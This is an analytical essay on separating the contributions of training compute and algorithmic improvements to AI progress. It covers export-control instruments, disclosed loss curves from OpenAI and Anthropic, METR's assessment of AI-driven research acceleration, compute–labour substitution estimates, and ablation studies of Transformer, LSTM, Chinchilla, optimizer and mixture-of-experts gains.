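The bias can also go the other way. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, far more than the smaller model would get under the best split of compute between parameters and data. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' equation, the larger model's loss is lower by 0.100. With the best split at both compute budgets, the difference would have been only 0.075. Comparing the two models therefore probably overstates the benefit of compute, and so understates progress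 from other sources.

### Instruments and chip limits

Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but doesn't otherwise affect capability. For example, a factory fire might delay chip deliveries to some developers, effectively at random, after they have settled on their methods. The developers with and without delays would have equally good methods on average, so an analyst could calculate the effect of compute alone by dividing the difference in their average scores by the difference in their average log compute.

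The closest published attempt seems to be *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the cost of researchers relative to compute. Its outcome is research compute per employee, so it measures how readily companies substitute between researchers and compute, not how compute affects a model. Wages would be a poor instrument for studying compute's effect on capability, because places that pay more may attract better researchers, who also produce better algorithms.

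American limits on chip exports to China could help separate the effect of compute from other factors, because they affected some developers far more than others, but Chinese developers still had several sources of compute. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips by processing power and by the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a weakened version of its H100, to comply with them. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 older A100 chips from before the controls, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips.

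The limits probably changed the algorithms too, which is a bigger problem. *Whack-a-Chip* describes Chinese laboratories using better training software to make up for weaker chips, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the limits pushed engineers towards efficiency. If the limits cut a company's compute tenfold and its engineers respond by making training three times as efficient, effective compute falls only 3.3-fold. An analyst who uses the limits as an instrument will then estimate the effect of compute at about half its true size.

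*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares companies affected by the controls with similar unaffected ones, but it measures financial performance. No published study appears to have used a credible instrument to estimate the effect of training compute on capability. Even a clean interruption in chip supply might not isolate the effect of compute at the frontier, because there are so few developers that the affected ones could easily have better or worse methods than the rest by chance.

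## What developers' internal records and spending show

Regressions on released models depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute, because developers often keep the real figures private. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the pretraining losses of their models, including some they had not released, and Anthropic also gave an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. These disclosures come from the companies' own records, but they are still observational evidence, and the companies chose what to disclose.

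### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.76 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from e^0.76, or about 2.1, equally likely options, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. Pachocki measured the losses on OpenAI's own code, so they aren't comparable with the losses of Gopher or Chinchilla on ordinary text.

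The loss hardly changed for years and then fell steeply. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.732.

Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of GPT-4o using a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. When a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and the chart would hide most of a real improvement. The tokenizer changed long before 2026, so this can't explain the recent steep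 fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Pachocki does not separate the effect of research from that of compute or give compute figures for the individual models, so the same curve could result from training runs ten times larger or methods ten times more efficient.

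A fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a definite gain in effective compute, because nobody knows the irreducible loss for this code. If the rest of the loss shrinks with compute at the rate implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' revised constants, going from 0.91 to 0.76 took about 13 times more effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 1,100 times more if it is 0.7. The loss of OpenAI's best model is compatible with either value.

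### Similar loss, different capability

Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

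Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one capability score. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported these values from Kaplan's essay. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
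|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the gap is more than three years of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores rose by 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnets at the same loss.

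These comparisons are closer to an experiment than the regressions are, because pretraining quality was almost constant. They show that a weak base model was not the only thing limiting GPT-4o. They don't show that compute was unimportant, since reinforcement learning and a reasoning model's long answers also use compute. OpenAI could have gained the 22 points from a new method, the compute it used for that method, or, most likely, both.

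Loss can also improve faster than capability. According to 机器之心, METR calculated in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but that Epoch AI's index had not accelerated nearly as much. An analyst who measured progress by loss would therefore have missed most of the gains from reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and would probably exaggerate the speedup of 2026.

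### Less compute than outsiders thought

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

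Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed outside estimates of training compute, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, he worked through what a fourfold reduction in that figure would imply about the models' size and the chips used to train them. An error of that size could cause a regression based on outside estimates to overstate how much of the progress came from compute.

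A comparison with GPT-4.5 supports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Judging by its chips and training time, GPT-4.5 used between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it scored 137. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have scored above 149, which o3 had reached in April 2025. So at least one model scored more than 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with no more training compute, and probably less. "Algorithmic" progress here includes better data and post-training as well as better architectures.

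The disclosure is less informative about the very best models. Nesov notes that it covers only "most" of the year's releases, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish has no access to their data.

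Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the claim about algorithms, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for research, and a shortage could slow the discovery of the methods that keep each run small.

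### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the result.

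The main public evidence is the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models affect this estimate. In a newsletter review of the report, Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced the Mythos class, and no lasting change in pace.

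METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, and the growth in compute needed to double the pace of progress would have been hard to miss. Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing fivefold a year and had supplied half of its earlier progress. For compute alone to double the total pace, its contribution would have had to triple, which would require compute to grow by 5³, or 125-fold, a year. Even if compute had supplied all the earlier progress, it would have had to grow 25-fold a year.

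The finding is about the change in pace. METR did not show that compute had stopped mattering, because training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. OpenAI attributes less of its own speedup to automation. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI's Pachocki was explaining his company's pretraining loss and METR was explaining Anthropic's test scores.

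METR saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would become a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if a strict bottleneck is unlikely in the near term, doubling one of the four inputs could still help much more than doubling another.

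Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. It warns that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

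In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap. Anthropic was most determined to keep these details private, but they are the part of the investigation that outsiders most need to work out what limits progress.

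### A late arrival of reinforcement learning

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler cause for the acceleration. The whole industry's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI puts the rise since then at 14 points a year. But nostalgebraist finds that the speedup occurred in OpenAI's models, which were the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

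Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and was similar in size. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the pace should now be about four times the original, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. METR may therefore have measured the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. The 2024 speedup can be explained without AI research assistants, which were much weaker then.

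This is a good argument, and METR itself gives reasons why Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which it lists as a possible source of error. A slow start makes any later pace look like a larger acceleration.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published a month after METR's report, suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the whole explanation. The loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November, Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225, so the loss fell almost as far in those seven months as in the previous 14. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can't have caused this drop, so Anthropic must also have improved its base models, through better methods, better data, larger models or some combination. The steepest part came after the break that nostalgebraist dates to late 2025. Reinforcement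 learning could have started the acceleration and pretraining sustained it, possibly with help from AI researchers.

Model size further complicates the comparison, because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. If the jump came from model size, part of the apparent acceleration is a one-time increase in scale.

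The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic simply caught up on reinforcement learning, its pace should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. The three unreleased models in Kaplan's chart scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, but three scores are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

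### Could more researchers replace compute?

Even if AI can do the work of many researchers, its ideas still need testing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimates that overall progress has only doubled. Exaggeration probably explains some of the difference, but a real twelvefold gain in labour could also produce a much smaller gain in progress if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

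The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other in research. It is the percentage change in a company's chosen ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour can keep increasing research effort even when the supply of compute is fixed.

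A standard equation for research effort F is

F = [s·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and s is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute doesn't, starting from one unit of each input with s equal to a half.

| σ | Research effort with 12 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
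| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | None |
| 2.58 | 5.3 | None |

In the table, σ = 0.5 gives roughly METR's doubling, which is not enough to conclude that σ is 0.5. Anthropic's research compute did not stay fixed, the staff's estimate is very rough, and doubling research effort may not double progress.

### Two estimates from spending

Spending offers a way to estimate σ without seeing any research results. A well-run company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute. When relative prices change, the company adjusts the mix, and the size of the adjustment reveals how easily it can replace one input with the other. In the equation above this implies

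ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fitted this equation to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. It estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after accounting for uncertainty about the data. On this estimate, compute and researchers look highly substitutable.

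The equation treats a FLOP in 2024 as being as useful for research as a FLOP in 2014. But if a method has to prove itself on a model close to the frontier, each test becomes more expensive as frontier models grow. The study therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. If T is the compute of a frontier training run, that number is proportional to K/T, each experiment costs r·T, and the equation becomes

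ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. This estimate implies that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. The price of compute falls tenfold while wages stay the same, and frontier training runs and the company's research compute per researcher both grow 100-fold. If compute is counted in FLOP, its price falls tenfold and the company uses 100 times as much per researcher, which is a very strong response (σ = 2). If compute is counted in frontier experiments, its price rises tenfold, because each experiment needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher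 as before, so it does not respond to the price at all (σ = 0).

The analysts preferred the second version because adding T to the regression drastically changed the coefficient on relative prices, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck for automated research, but they shifted only slightly toward that view because of the quality of the data. The two results still differed when they dropped 2024, used only later years or used only DeepMind's data.

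### Objections to the estimates

The study's measure of research compute has a serious problem. The study had a ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and it applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes research compute a fixed multiple of training compute and the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. The second regression already controls for training compute, so only headcount is left to explain. The estimate near zero therefore means that headcount hardly moved with relative prices after accounting for the growth of training runs, which may reflect real complementarity or may equally reflect how fast a young company can hire.

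The first estimate also assumes that research compute grew as fast as training compute. If it grew more slowly, the true σ for raw compute would be lower than 2.58. Wages are uncertain too, because for many of the years covered the analysts had to piece them together from job advertisements and salary websites. The headcounts include staff who do no research. There is also selection bias, because a company with an unusually promising research programme may both buy more compute and pay higher wages.

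Other objections accept the estimates but question what they imply for AI systems that do research. The data describe companies hiring more people of roughly the same kind. No company could hire researchers who think ten times faster or are far better at choosing experiments, and such researchers might get more out of each FLOP even if a larger number of ordinary ones would not.

Better algorithms could also relax the compute limit. If a company makes its models twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and, if the experiments benefit equally, twice as many experiments. Because both inputs to research grow, it matters much less whether they are complements. The benefit disappears if every experiment has to be near frontier scale and the company uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable frontier model. It remains if the company stops enlarging its frontier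 models for a while, or if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method gives reliable answers at a thousandth of frontier scale, the compute for one frontier-scale experiment can run a thousand smaller ones. The study's estimate is unaffected as long as the ratio of experiment scale to frontier scale stays constant, but AI researchers would loosen the bottleneck if they became better at extrapolating from small runs.

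Better records could settle part of the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of the measurements that the company has begun to publish. With several years of such figures from several companies, analysts could replace the fixed ratio with real data and see whether the number of frontier experiments per researcher has stayed constant.

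## Experiments that change the architecture or the training method

Company records can show that progress sped up, but they rarely show which method was responsible. A controlled ablation can identify the method because it changes only one component of training.

The researcher picks a loss that the model can reach with and without the component, then trains both versions to that loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute used without the component divided by the compute used with it.

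Each version also needs its own tuning, which means trying different values for settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). A value that works well for one version may work badly for the other, in which case the experiment measures the effect of the tuning instead of the effect of the component.

### Small models at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. They divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs. Their main example of a compute-dependent advance is the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They estimated from published translation results that the Transformer gave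 a 20-fold to 50-fold gain over earlier designs.

They then tested five smaller changes on nanoGPT, a public program for training versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. For each change, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model took to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Change | What it does | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
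|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents how far apart tokens are | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less movement of data on the chip | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less information about earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
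| Sparse attention | Looks at only some of the earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent changes harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the "independent" changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. One possible reason is that the models were trained for only 50,000 steps, while a full run of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000.

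The larger model's published losses and gains also contradict each other. Its best loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.535 with multi-query attention, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. Both versions must have matched the unmodified model within 50,000 steps, so by the study's own formula both gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, the two changes went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would support the classification more strongly. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence about how either change scales.

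### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replacing one component at a time with an older one. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. The latest revision of their paper, from November 2026, gives these gains.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
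|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

They also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reversing the changes to activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33 times.

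Separate ablations can overstate the combined gain from components that depend on each other. Suppose two components are useless alone but give a threefold gain together. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so multiplying the results of the two ablations gives a ninefold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in the Model T.

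The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. The combined gain of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains come from individual training runs. In a footnote, the paper reports that individual runs would put the combined gain at 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. In Sanderson and colleagues' results, multiplying the separate gains from the three compute-independent changes gives 3.65 for the small model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Multiplying separate gains probably exaggerates progress, but perhaps by much less than the comparison of 1.33 with 3.55 suggests.

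The paper also compares the modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but would have been 21.7 times as efficient if the gains multiplied. This is mostly the same shortfall as in the first comparison, because both figures include a roughly sixfold gain from replacing the LSTM with the retro Transformer. That gain is multiplied by 1.33 in the measured figure and by 3.55 in the predicted one.

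### Why a gain can grow with compute

All of these gains are small, and a loss of 5.3 is very poor by modern standards. To learn what happens in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. They then fitted a power law to each design's lowest loss at each level of compute.

The fitted curve is L = E + k·C^(−s) for the LSTM and L = E + m·C^(−t) for the retro Transformer. C is training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, set to 1.9 for both. The exponents s and t determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

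Suppose a Transformer trained with C FLOP has the same loss as an LSTM trained with C′ FLOP. Then k·C′^(−s) = m·C^(−t), and solving for C′ gives the Transformer's gain:

C′/C = (k/m)^(1/s) · C^(t/s − 1)

If the exponents s and t are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If t is larger than s, the gain grows without limit as compute grows. The fits gave k = 39.7, s = 0.067, m = 74.9 and t = 0.089, so the power of C is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the gain.

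| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6.5 |
| 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 |

The Transformer is the same in every row, but its advantage is 200 times larger in the last row than in the first because developers train larger models with it. The paper's figure for the last row, which uses its estimate of a 2023 compute budget, is about 1,300. It differs slightly from the table's figure because the published exponents are rounded.

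Most of the other changes did not have this property. The modern Transformer's exponent was 0.093, barely above the retro version's 0.089, and Transformers trained with SGD scaled at a similar rate to those trained with AdamW. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on these results, sums up improvements to the core learning algorithm as the Transformer plus "another maybe 10×" since 2018.

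### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Changing the rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens also produced a gain that grows with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more tokens for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

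At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The revised scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The difference grows with the compute budget because the two rules divide each increase in compute differently between parameters and tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of training models to measure it. They took the loss that the Chinchilla equation predicts for Kaplan's allocation, then calculated how much compute the best allocation would need to reach the same loss. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which contain the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The revised constants give smaller gains.

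| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, original constants | Gain, revised constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.7 |

At 10^19 FLOP, a researcher comparing the two rules would have found no difference between them. The mistake in Kaplan's rule wasted a lot of compute only when developers applied it to much larger models.

For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues split the gain of about 1,300 into a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule and a factor of 3.7 from changing the rule. The revised constants would attribute more of the gain to the Transformer and less to the rule change, but leave the product unchanged. Innovations that they treat as equally useful at every scale multiply the gain by another 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTM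 to Transformer accounts for 72% of that total. For a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of about 20.

If this is right, compute limited progress in two ways. More compute improved models directly, and the amount of compute determined how much the best algorithms helped.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and used roughly 10^17 FLOP. According to the fitted curves, a retro Transformer could match it with about 8 × 10^15 FLOP, a 13-fold gain. Larger gains are extrapolations, and estimating the gain at a 2023 compute budget assumes that the Transformer's curve holds for about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The LSTM's curve has to hold for about eight, because an LSTM would need much more compute to match the Transformer.

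Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they varied the gap without fixing a measured point, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because the second test also changes the predicted losses for models they had trained.

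They reply that the 95% confidence interval for each exponent extends at most 0.001 either way, while the gap between the exponents is 0.022, and that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all these tests. The narrow intervals are reassuring only if the power law continues to hold at larger scales, which small models can't establish. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the latest figure. The evidence that the Transformer mattered more than the other changes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

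It is harder to judge whether the comparison was fair to the LSTM. The team chose learning rates from short trials that used 5% of the full token budget, and used a one-layer LSTM because two layers did worse. Their Transformer exponent agrees with an independent study, but they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They concede that more extensive tuning could improve the LSTM's exponent, which would shrink the extrapolated gain.

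The result also doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, in 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. This is partly because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, and these runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, against 128 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Developers in 2017 had only the older LSTM, but the xLSTM results suggest that other designs could have delivered much of the Transformer's gain.

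### When tuning looks like progress

Poor tuning can produce effects as large as most of the gains in these ablations. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that a standard recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, which several earlier studies had used as their baseline, had a badly chosen learning rate. Changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as efficient, a gain as large as many new optimisers had claimed over such baselines.

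Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care and found no gain over AdamW greater than 1.4 times. The gain from the best alternatives, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls, so comparing unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking.

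This looked like a scale-dependent improvement that fades in large runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fading to the training settings. The best learning rate and other settings change with model size, and researchers can't afford a full search for every large model. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted the settings by rules derived from theory, Muon and two similar optimisers kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when the settings were adjusted incorrectly.

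Wen and colleagues also used fitted formulas to adjust their settings for model size, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the adjusted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Muon may therefore have had slightly worse settings in the largest comparison. The two studies also trained on different amounts of data per parameter, so both results could be correct.

Such disagreements are hard to avoid because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. A slightly bad setting can therefore hide a real gain or create a false one. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each component, which guards against the worst errors, but the gains of 1.17 or 1.44 they measured are small enough for tuning errors to matter.

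### Mixture of experts and newer methods

The experiments leave out many of the methods in current models. DeepSeek-V3 combines a mixture of many small experts with a compressed form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses a variant of Muon. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at innovations from 2023, so their study does not cover most of these methods. They acknowledge that later ones, including reinforcement learning, may also be scale-dependent.

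For mixture-of-experts models, they took at most a twofold gain from earlier papers and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this understates how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. The best evidence for that view is *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), for which Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models. They found that the gain over a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, rose with the compute budget and with the share of experts left idle.

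Tian and colleagues used runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data, using less than a seventh of the compute.

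That is strong evidence that the gain can exceed 2, but a single large comparison can't show how the gain changes with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis in which loss falls with the number of active parameters at the same rate as in a dense model, and adding experts may mainly change the constants. If so, the advantage would eventually stop growing. Even a constant gain of 7 would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total more than threefold if it multiplied with the other gains.

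### Finding methods that work only at scale

If the most valuable methods show little benefit in small experiments, a laboratory without much compute may never discover them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, and concludes that a shortage of compute could slow even automated AI research.

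Tom Davidson, lead author of the study that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers have.

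The experiments in this section give Davidson's argument some support. Tian and colleagues predicted the gain of a run more than ten times larger than any in their fit. Gundlach and colleagues found the LSTM's worse exponent with models that trained in a few days on eight old chips. A researcher who compares slopes across several sizes can notice a scale-dependent improvement long before its gain becomes large, but only if the method works at small scale and the researcher tunes it well. The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's would have been easy to miss at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules do equally well.

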